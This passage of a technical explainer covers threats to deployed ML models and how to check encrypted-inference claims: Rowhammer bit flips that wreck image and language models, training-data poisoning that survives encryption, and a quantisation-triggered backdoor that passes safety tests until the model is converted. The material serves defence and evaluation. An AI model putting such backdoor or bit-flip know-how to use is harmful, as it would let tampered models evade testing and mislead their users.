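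The phone's operating system or TEE is a better place to check for tampering. Even then, a company shouldn't rely on an answer just because it came from its own app. For example, the owner of a phone might gain a lot by altering a face-recognition model that approves bank transfers.

### Bit flips after loading

Tags and signatures protect a file until a program checks it. The weights then usually sit in memory for hours or days, and nothing checks them again. Rowhammer attacks exploit a physical weakness of memory chips, in which accessing one row of cells very frequently can flip bits in neighbouring rows. An attacker who runs a program on a shared machine can use this to change another user's memory.

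Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's A6000. They found only eight bits they could flip in the parts of memory they tested, but flipping just one reduced the accuracy of each of five image networks from between 57% and 80% to 0.1% or less.

Those networks stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which include an exponent. Flipping the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.37 becomes about 24,000. Two of the four flips tested hit this bit. The other two hit less important bits and had almost no effect.

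Quantisation limits the damage a flipped bit can do. As *TFL* (2026) points out, an 8-bit integer stays between −128 and 127 whichever bit flips. The worst flip changes a weight by 128 steps, or 1.28 at a scale of 0.01.

However, quantised models still contain some numbers of higher precision. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on these numbers. In an 8-bit image network, each bias is typically a 32-bit integer. If the weights and inputs both have a scale of 0.01, each step in the bias is worth 0.0001, and flipping its second-highest bit changes it by 2³⁰ steps, or about 107,000. A random flip in the 8-bit weights of ResNet-18 had a median effect of zero on accuracy, while one in the high-precision numbers lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points.

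Carefully chosen bit flips can also damage models with integer weights. *SBFA* (2025) and *SilentStriker* (2025) describe such attacks on quantised language models. The SilentStriker attack is designed to keep the model's text fluent so that users don't notice the damage.

| Attack | Model | Target | Flips | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | ResNet-50, 16-bit floating point | Exponent of one weight | 1 | Accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1% |
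| Abumandour and colleagues | ResNet-18, 8-bit | Any bit of the high-precision numbers | 4 (median) | Accuracy fell from 96% to the level of guessing |
| *SBFA* | Language models, 8-bit | Chosen integer weights | Often 1, at most 7 | Accuracy fell to near zero |
| *SilentStriker* | Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | Chosen bits | 20 | Sharp fall on school mathematics |
| *SilentStriker* | Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit floating point | Chosen bits | 40 | Sharp fall on school mathematics |

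Most attacks that target individual bits require the attacker to know the weights, so keeping the weights secret helps prevent them. However, Abumandour and colleagues' attack requires knowledge of only the architecture. On a real server with the memory's built-in Rowhammer protection switched on, it reduced the median accuracy of six image networks and four language models to within 2.2 points of guessing.

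They also tested two defences. Limiting the values that pass between layers made no difference, because 8-bit networks already do this. A system that answers from a randomly chosen layer raised the median number of flips for ResNet-18 from four to six, but the attack still succeeded every time. Keeping spare copies of the high-precision numbers and often checking the originals against them might be more promising. In some of the image networks, these numbers make up only about 0.2% of the parameter bits.

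The program could also check all the weights from time to time. A B200 can read a 35 GB model from memory in under 5 milliseconds, so computing a simple checksum every minute would take little time. However, users could get wrong answers for up to a minute after the weights are changed.

Error-correcting memory no longer looks like a sufficient defence against bit flips, as it did in 2025. It stores extra bits that let the hardware correct one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. On the A6000 it slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) induced up to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on cards of the same generation. With error correction on, an A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one forced a reset. They also used multiple flips to take control of the host computer, which would let an intruder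 rewrite the weights directly.

In *GPUHammer*, the same attack produced no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards tested, or on cards with HBM, the memory in Nvidia's large data-centre processors. A customer can also prevent the paper's attack on weights by renting a whole graphics processor. That attack required the attacker's data and the victim's to share a bank of memory, which can't happen if each customer has a separate card.

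### Poison that arrives before encryption

*Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) lists data encryption as a countermeasure to manipulated training data. This is right for one case, in which the encryption is authenticated and the attacker doesn't have the key. A hospital that stores its X-rays this way can detect whether such an attacker has relabelled them.

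These checks don't detect poison added before encryption, such as the white squares if someone at the hospital put them there. The tags still match, and a signed manifest only confirms that the data hasn't changed since it was signed. If the data stays encrypted during training, the people running the training can't look for odd squares either.

Homomorphic encryption doesn't stop a malicious server from adding poisoned data. In the toy scheme, a mask of (0, 0, 0) with b = 256 decrypts to 2 under any key, so a server can make valid ciphertexts of any numbers it chooses. Khalid and colleagues' own attack left the original MNIST digits unchanged and added 2,100 noisy ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.3%. A server could do the same to an encrypted dataset without decrypting any of it.

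Tayyab (2021), in *Cryptographic Based Secure Model on Dataset for Deep Learning Algorithms*, makes a stronger claim for a scheme that combines SHA-512, a standard hash function, with homomorphic encryption:

1. The software computes a hash of each image with its label and adds it to the data.
2. It encrypts everything and stores it in the cloud.
3. Before training, it downloads and decrypts the data and computes the hashes again.
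4. If they match, training starts. Otherwise the software stops.

The network therefore trains on readable data. The library described as homomorphic is Fernet, the conventional authenticated encryption that Datumaro also uses. Fernet already adds an authentication tag, so the SHA-512 hash adds almost nothing to tamper detection.

The paper reports that the scheme detects 98% of attacks, including poisoning. But comparing hashes should detect almost every change made after step 1 and none made before it. The paper defines its detection rate as true positives divided by all the model's outcomes, which looks more like a measure of the network's performance than of the hash check's. The 98% figure is therefore not good evidence that the scheme can recognise poisoned images.

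Khalid and colleagues also suggest having several cloud companies train the same network and comparing the results. This would cost two or three times as much and could expose one dishonest company, but it would miss poisoned data in the original dataset, which would affect all the copies equally.

The owner has to check the data for poisoning before encrypting it, ideally where it is collected. If several hospitals pool encrypted records, each should inspect and sign its own. The signatures will help the hospitals find out whose records are responsible if the finished model behaves strangely, but they won't show that the records are clean.

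### Behaviour that appears on quantisation

Rounding errors in a network's weights usually cancel out, but an attacker can arrange for them to add up. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and 100 weights of 0.376. The weighted sum is 37.6, and a bias of −37.8 brings the total to −0.2, so ReLU outputs 0. Quantisation with a step of 0.01 rounds every weight to 0.38. The weighted sum becomes 38 and the total becomes 0.2, so ReLU now outputs 0.2.

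Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Ma and colleagues that uses such errors to hide a backdoor. The backdoor is inactive in the full-precision model, where tests can't detect it, and activates when a standard tool converts the weights to 8-bit integers. Someone could publish a model that passes every safety test but becomes dangerous when people quantise it for their phones. Quantisation can also change a model's behaviour by accident, for example by clipping a few large weights that matter in rare cases.

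The owner should therefore test the quantised file itself, and test the 4-bit and 8-bit versions separately because they round differently. Running the original and quantised models on the same images and examining every disagreement would reveal more than comparing their accuracy. But a backdoor triggered by a white square will stay hidden unless a test image contains the square.

Each quantised file needs its own signature, since the original model's signature doesn't cover the converted bytes. If the conversion always gives the same output, a second person can repeat it and compare hashes. That would expose tampering during conversion, but not a backdoor already in the original model.

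### Proving that a server did the computation

A malicious server can hold the right weights but run the model with different ones. Under homomorphic encryption, it can also skip layers to save money or return an encryption of "no fracture" for every patient, and the client would decrypt a plausible answer.

Spot checks are the simplest defence. The client mixes in test images for which it already has the model's correct answers, computed by the owner on a trusted machine. Because the images are encrypted, the server can't tell the test images from the real ones. If it falsifies one answer in ten at random, 20 test images will expose it with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If it falsifies only one answer in a thousand, the probability is 2%.

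The client should be careful about reporting spoiled answers to the server, because whoever controls the server may be able to work out the key from which of their changes spoiled an answer, as with the decryption errors described earlier.

For stronger assurance, the server can supply a mathematical proof that it did the computation correctly. These proofs are useful because checking a result can take much less work than producing it. Suppose a server multiplies two matrices:

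| W | X | Claimed product |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (3, 4) | (5, 6), (7, 8) | (19, 22), (43, 50) |

The client picks a random vector that the server couldn't predict, such as (1, 2). Multiplying X by it gives (17, 23), and multiplying W by that gives (63, 143). Multiplying the claimed product by (1, 2) also gives (63, 143), so the answer passes. If the server had changed 22 to 23, the client would have got 65 instead of 63. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 3 million multiplications, while the usual way of computing the product takes a billion. With a single image instead of a batch, X is a vector, so the client saves no work.

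Cao and colleagues cite two systems that prove more than a single multiplication. In SafetyNets, the server proves its work by answering a series of random questions from the client. pvCNN produces a short proof without this exchange and can keep the weights secret. But Cao and colleagues warn that such systems may miss subtle changes to the weights that make the answers wrong for only a few inputs. The proof should therefore refer to an owner-signed hash of the weights. Otherwise, the server could run the wrong model correctly and still produce a valid proof.

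Proofs take much longer to generate for encrypted computation, because they have to cover all the operations on masks and noise. When researchers at Zama first proved a complete TFHE bootstrapping in 2024, generating the proof took about 20 minutes, although checking it took milliseconds. At that speed, proving 10,000 table lookups, enough for a small image network, would take 139 days on one machine. Newer methods are probably faster, but they would have to be more than 3,000 times faster to finish in an hour.

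Running the homomorphic software inside a TEE would be a compromise that needs less computation. The TEE's signed report shows which program and weights the server used, and the patient's image stays encrypted even inside the TEE. An attacker who breaks into the TEE or forges its report could return false answers but couldn't read the image.

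## Checking a scheme's claimed cost and protection

Papers and product pages usually describe an encrypted model as almost as accurate as the original, fast enough to use, and secure. Before relying on such a claim, a buyer or reviewer can ask these questions:

| Claim | Questions |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Did the same network classify the same images without encryption? How many images and training runs does the result rest on? How much accuracy did quantisation, substitute activations and encryption noise each take away? |
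| Speed | Is this the time for one input or an average over a batch? Does it include creating the keys, sending keys and data, and the client's own work? How much memory did the system need, and on what hardware? |
| Protection | What is the security level in bits? Who holds each key? Which values does anyone decrypt along the way? May the attacker alter data, or only read it? |

### Accuracy

The proper baseline is a plaintext twin, which is the same network running on the same test images without encryption. But the twin has often lost some accuracy already, because the developer quantised it or replaced ReLU with a polynomial to make encryption possible. Measuring the network after every change separates the losses. With invented figures, the measurements might look like this:

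| Version | Accuracy | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with ReLU and 32-bit weights | 93.0% | |
| Retrained with a polynomial instead of ReLU | 91.2% | 1.8 points |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 90.4% | 0.8 points |
| Encrypted | 90.2% | 0.2 points |

The developer could honestly advertise a loss of 0.2 points, but a customer who replaces the original network with the encrypted one loses 2.8. More precise encryption could recover only 0.2 of those 2.8 points.

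Developers can also measure encryption noise directly. HEIR, Google's compiler for turning ordinary programs into homomorphic ones, has a debugging mode that decrypts values as the program runs. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, reports that a small credit-card fraud detector had lost about two bits of precision by the end of its computation. Compiler settings can recover some of that precision, but they make the program slower.

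Tests run under encryption often use too few examples to measure accuracy precisely, as some of FHEON's did. *Reliability Analysis of Fully Homomorphic Encryption Systems Under Memory Faults* (2025) used 500 examples from each dataset. A comparison of the encrypted and unencrypted versions is more precise if both classify the same images and the paper counts the answers that changed. For example, if encryption makes six right answers wrong and four wrong answers right in a test of 500 images, accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, although ten answers changed.

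Training adds another source of chance, because networks that start from different random weights end up with slightly different scores. Comparing separately trained networks therefore requires several runs of each, but Mihara's encrypted training on a graphics card, for example, used only one set of starting weights. This variation disappears if the encrypted network uses the weights of its unencrypted counterpart.

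Another useful check is whether a paper's figures agree with each other. The abstract of *PRISM* (Elkhatib, Sekmen and Hasan, 2025) gives 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.42 seconds per encrypted image, but the table comparing the method with earlier work gives 89.65% and 17.38 seconds.

### Speed

Suppose a CKKS system takes 400 seconds to classify a batch of 4,096 X-rays. It puts the first pixel of every X-ray into one ciphertext, the second pixel into another, and so on. The average is 400 / 4,096, or about 0.1 seconds per X-ray, and a brochure might well quote that figure. But all the results arrive together at the end, so each patient waits the full 400 seconds. Classifying a single X-ray also takes 400 seconds, because the server does the same work on nearly empty ciphertexts.

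Filling the batch may take even longer. A clinic that takes one X-ray a minute would need 68 hours to collect 4,096. The server can't complete the batch with other clinics' X-rays, because all the X-rays in a ciphertext must be encrypted under the same key. The system would be of little use in an emergency department, but it would suit a hospital that wants to re-examine its archive, since it could process about 370,000 X-rays in ten hours.

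Claimed speed-ups need the same scrutiny. Ran, Gong and colleagues (2026) report that *FEnc²*, a method for arranging data inside ciphertexts, cut running time by a factor of up to 228 on a graphics processor. They measured this with a small network on MNIST, using the largest batch that fitted into memory. For a larger network on ImageNet, the factor was at most 4.55. Batching does not always reduce the time per image. Elkhatib and colleagues' abstract gives 24,000 seconds for 10,000 images, which is 2.4 seconds each, the same as for a single image.

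A single timing can leave out much of the time a scheme takes, as Kun's fraud detector shows. The server took 2.0 seconds to evaluate the network on an encrypted transaction. Setting up the encryption took another 2.2 seconds and preparing the model took 0.6, but neither step has to be repeated for each transaction. Kun notes that these figures exclude creating and uploading each user's keys, as well as any communication delay. The larger examples compiled with HEIR took between 30 seconds and 20 minutes on one processor thread and needed 60 to 90 GB of memory.

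The slowdown also depends on the baseline. Kun compares the 2 seconds with 0.5 milliseconds for the unencrypted network, a factor of 4,000. But the network needs only about 19,000 multiplications, which would take 0.02 milliseconds on a processor that does a billion per second. Most of the 0.5 milliseconds is probably software overhead, so a well-tuned plaintext program might be closer to 100,000 times faster than the encrypted one.

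For a recommendation model, Kun reports only a 50-fold slowdown, from 10 milliseconds to about 500. But the encrypted version ran on a large graphics processor and the unencrypted one on an ordinary processor. Kun discloses this difference, which many product pages would leave out.

### Protection

Settings below the usual 128-bit security level tend to make the software faster, so a speed comparison should hold the level constant. Sunscreen, which makes a homomorphic compiler, estimates in its *Performance comparisons* that its own product and one rival provide 128 bits, two other rivals 118, and a fourth rival about 94. Breaking 94-bit security would take about 17 billion (2³⁴) times less work than breaking 128-bit security. Abdinasibfar, Nuoskala and Michalas (2026) compare designs that combine homomorphic encryption with more compact ciphers, and sensibly separate the 128-bit settings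 from measurements below that level.

The question about keys has to cover every copy, including any that users share, as they do in Bel-0's preview.

Descriptions of what stays encrypted can be vague. Elkhatib and colleagues write that their system runs "most" of the network's operations on encrypted data. Their network also clamps the values entering each activation function, capping any that are too large. Clamping requires comparing numbers, which CKKS can't do directly, so a reviewer should ask whether the encrypted network includes this step and, if so, whether anyone decrypts the values first.

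A scheme described as "secure" is often secure only against an honest-but-curious server, so a malicious server could still falsify the answers. The results of security tests also depend on how hard the simulated attacker tries. For example, some of the locked models described earlier seemed useless to a thief, but fine-tuning made them usable.

### The June 2026 vision study

In June 2026, Shah, Virani and Srivastava reported in *Homomorphic Encryptions for Privacy Preserving Vision* that encrypting images hardly affects a network's accuracy and may even improve it. They trained three small networks on unencrypted images, then ran them on encrypted ones under CKKS with TenSEAL, a Python library, leaving the weights unencrypted. The times below are the reported totals divided by 5,000 test images, except for CIFAR-10, where the paper used 1,000 images and gives the time per image.

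| Network | Dataset | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolution | MNIST | 97.14% | 98.90% | 0.89 s |
| One convolution | Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 90.65% | 90.71% | 0.94 s |
| One convolution | Fashion-MNIST | 87.40% | 87.39% | 0.95 s |
| Two convolutions and pooling | MNIST | 94.72% | 94.78% | 3.1 s |
| Two convolutions and pooling | Kuzushiji-MNIST | 88.46% | 87.66% | 2.9 s |
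| Two convolutions and pooling | Fashion-MNIST | 84.42% | 83.90% | 3.0 s |
| One convolution, colour | CIFAR-10 | 56.12% | 54.1% | 7.57 s |

On MNIST, the first network's accuracy rose by 1.76 percentage points under encryption. If both versions classified the same 5,000 images, errors fell from 143 to 55. Shah and colleagues suggest that the small errors in CKKS act as noise that reduces overfitting, but overfitting happens during training, and these weights were already fixed. Noise added after training changes only close decisions, and it should spoil some right answers as well as correct wrong ones. To produce this gain, it would have had to correct at least 88 of the 143 errors. The same network's accuracy changed by only 0.01 points on Fashion-MNIST.

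The paper reports no repeated runs, so it gives no measure of run-to-run variation. A rough calculation can partly make up for this. If the two scores came from separate random sets of 5,000 images, chance differences between the sets would typically shift the gap between the scores by about 0.3 points. The reported gain is six times as large, so it is very unlikely to be chance. A mistake in the comparison is a more likely explanation than a benefit of encryption.

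Other figures support this. A score of 90.65% on 5,000 images would mean 4,532.5 correct answers, which is impossible. Scores of 90.71% and 87.39% on 5,000 images, and 56.12% on 1,000, would also require a fractional number of correct answers. Shah and colleagues may have used different images for some scores, or averaged over batches of unequal size. They also chose their encryption settings using test images, and acknowledge that this makes the test accuracy more like training accuracy.

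The other results make a small accuracy loss plausible for networks of this kind, but they measure only the effect of encryption noise. The unencrypted networks already squared their values instead of using ReLU and averaged neighbouring values instead of taking the largest, and the paper doesn't show how those substitutions affected accuracy. The two-point loss on CIFAR-10 is unimpressive because the unencrypted network reached only 56%, compared with more than 92% for the ResNet-20 that Njungle and colleagues ran under encryption.

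The software handled one image at a time, so the reported times aren't lowered by averaging over a batch. The paper doesn't describe the computer, the memory needed, the size of the keys or the time to send them. It reports 0.95 seconds per Fashion-MNIST image at the smaller ring degree, but 1.31 seconds in a separate test, and doesn't explain the difference. Shah and colleagues attribute the threefold slowdown in the second network to its extra layers, but they also doubled the ring degree, which doubles the time by their own measurements. The newest software they cite is from March 2022, so their times are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

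**Who decrypts.** The networks with one convolution stay encrypted from the first layer to the last. In the other network, some party decrypts the values before the pooling step and again before the second convolution, rearranges them, and encrypts them again. Shah and colleagues did this because TenSEAL's documentation didn't explain how to rearrange encrypted values after a convolution. They don't say who the party is, but it must have the secret key, and the protection depends entirely on the answer:

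- If the **server** decrypts, it can read the original image too, and the encryption protects nothing from it.
- If the **client** decrypts, the image stays private, but the client has to remain online and sees the network's internal values. The first convolution has 16 weights and, normally, one bias, and turns an image into 169 numbers. A client who sends in a random image therefore gets 169 equations for 17 unknowns and can solve for the whole layer.
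- If a **third party** decrypts, it sees a filtered 13-by-13 version of the picture, in which the digit may still be recognisable. It could also decrypt the original if the server passed it on.

Shah and colleagues argue that this step "theoretically presents no issues for data privacy", because rearranging the values requires only the filter's size and spacing, not its weights. That argument makes most sense if the client decrypts, but it leaves out what the client can learn from the values.

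The paper doesn't give a security level in bits. TenSEAL is built on Microsoft's SEAL library, which by default rejects settings below 128 bits, so the level is probably adequate. The paper doesn't specify whether the server might alter the computation, and nothing in the design would detect such a change. The paper is a reasonable demonstration that small networks can classify encrypted images, but it is not evidence that encryption makes them more accurate or that the two-convolution version keeps images private from its server.

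### A public benchmark

A buyer could compare systems more easily if they all did the same task under the same rules. HEBench was a framework for this, and *A New FHE Benchmarking Suite* (Alexandru, Bergamaschi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer one from HomomorphicEncryption.org, a standards group. The paper argues that existing figures apply only to particular libraries, isolated operations or individual papers.

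FHE Benchmarking's *ML Inference Workload* asks submitters to classify encrypted MNIST digits, either one at a time or in batches of 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The main rules are:

- The settings must provide at least 128 bits of security against an honest-but-curious server, and submitters must explain why they do.
- A single answer must be correct, and a batch must be at least 90% accurate.
- Submitters run the organisers' test program three times and may not change it. It records time, memory, storage, data transfer and accuracy.
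- Submitters may process data before encryption and after decryption, but must document it.
- Closed-source software and special hardware are allowed. FHE Benchmarking recommends a standard type of 96-core cloud server for software entries and asks others to name their accelerators.

The organisers collect the entries in a results table with links to the code. The documentation of the *FHE Benchmarking Suite* also shows a run of the reference program that submitters replace with their own:

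| | One image | 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Creating keys | 2.4 s | 1.1 s |
| Encrypting the input | 0.2 s | 4.9 s |
| Server computation | 13.4 s | 1,119 s |
| Decrypting the result | 0.3 s | 2.7 s |
| Reported total | 29.4 s | 1,141 s |
| Size of keys | 1.0 GB | 1.0 GB |
| Size of encrypted input | 5 MB | 500 MB |

The 29.4-second total includes 12.7 seconds that the test program spent preparing its own data. It leaves out the time needed to send the keys, because everything ran on one machine. Sending them would take about 80 seconds at 100 megabits per second. The batch took 11.2 seconds per image, hardly less than an image processed alone, because the program gives each image its own ciphertext. The encrypted network classified 96 of the 100 digits correctly, and the unencrypted version classified 97.

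Submitters may change the network as long as they document it, and the 90% accuracy threshold is low for MNIST, where a classifier with no hidden layer can reach about 92%. The fastest entry might be fastest because it uses a simpler network, so buyers should consider accuracy and time together.

Companies have begun to build on the suite. Niobium (2026), which runs an encrypted cloud service, published its own version of the MNIST program in October, but its announcement includes no timings.

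The organisers plan to add CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 and eventually BERT, a small language model by today's standards, with batches of up to a million inputs. *THOR* (2025) ran BERT under encryption on an A100 graphics processor in about 10 minutes for a text of 128 tokens, with a 0.8% drop in accuracy. At that speed, a batch of 1,000 texts would take one A100 a week, and a million would take 19 years.
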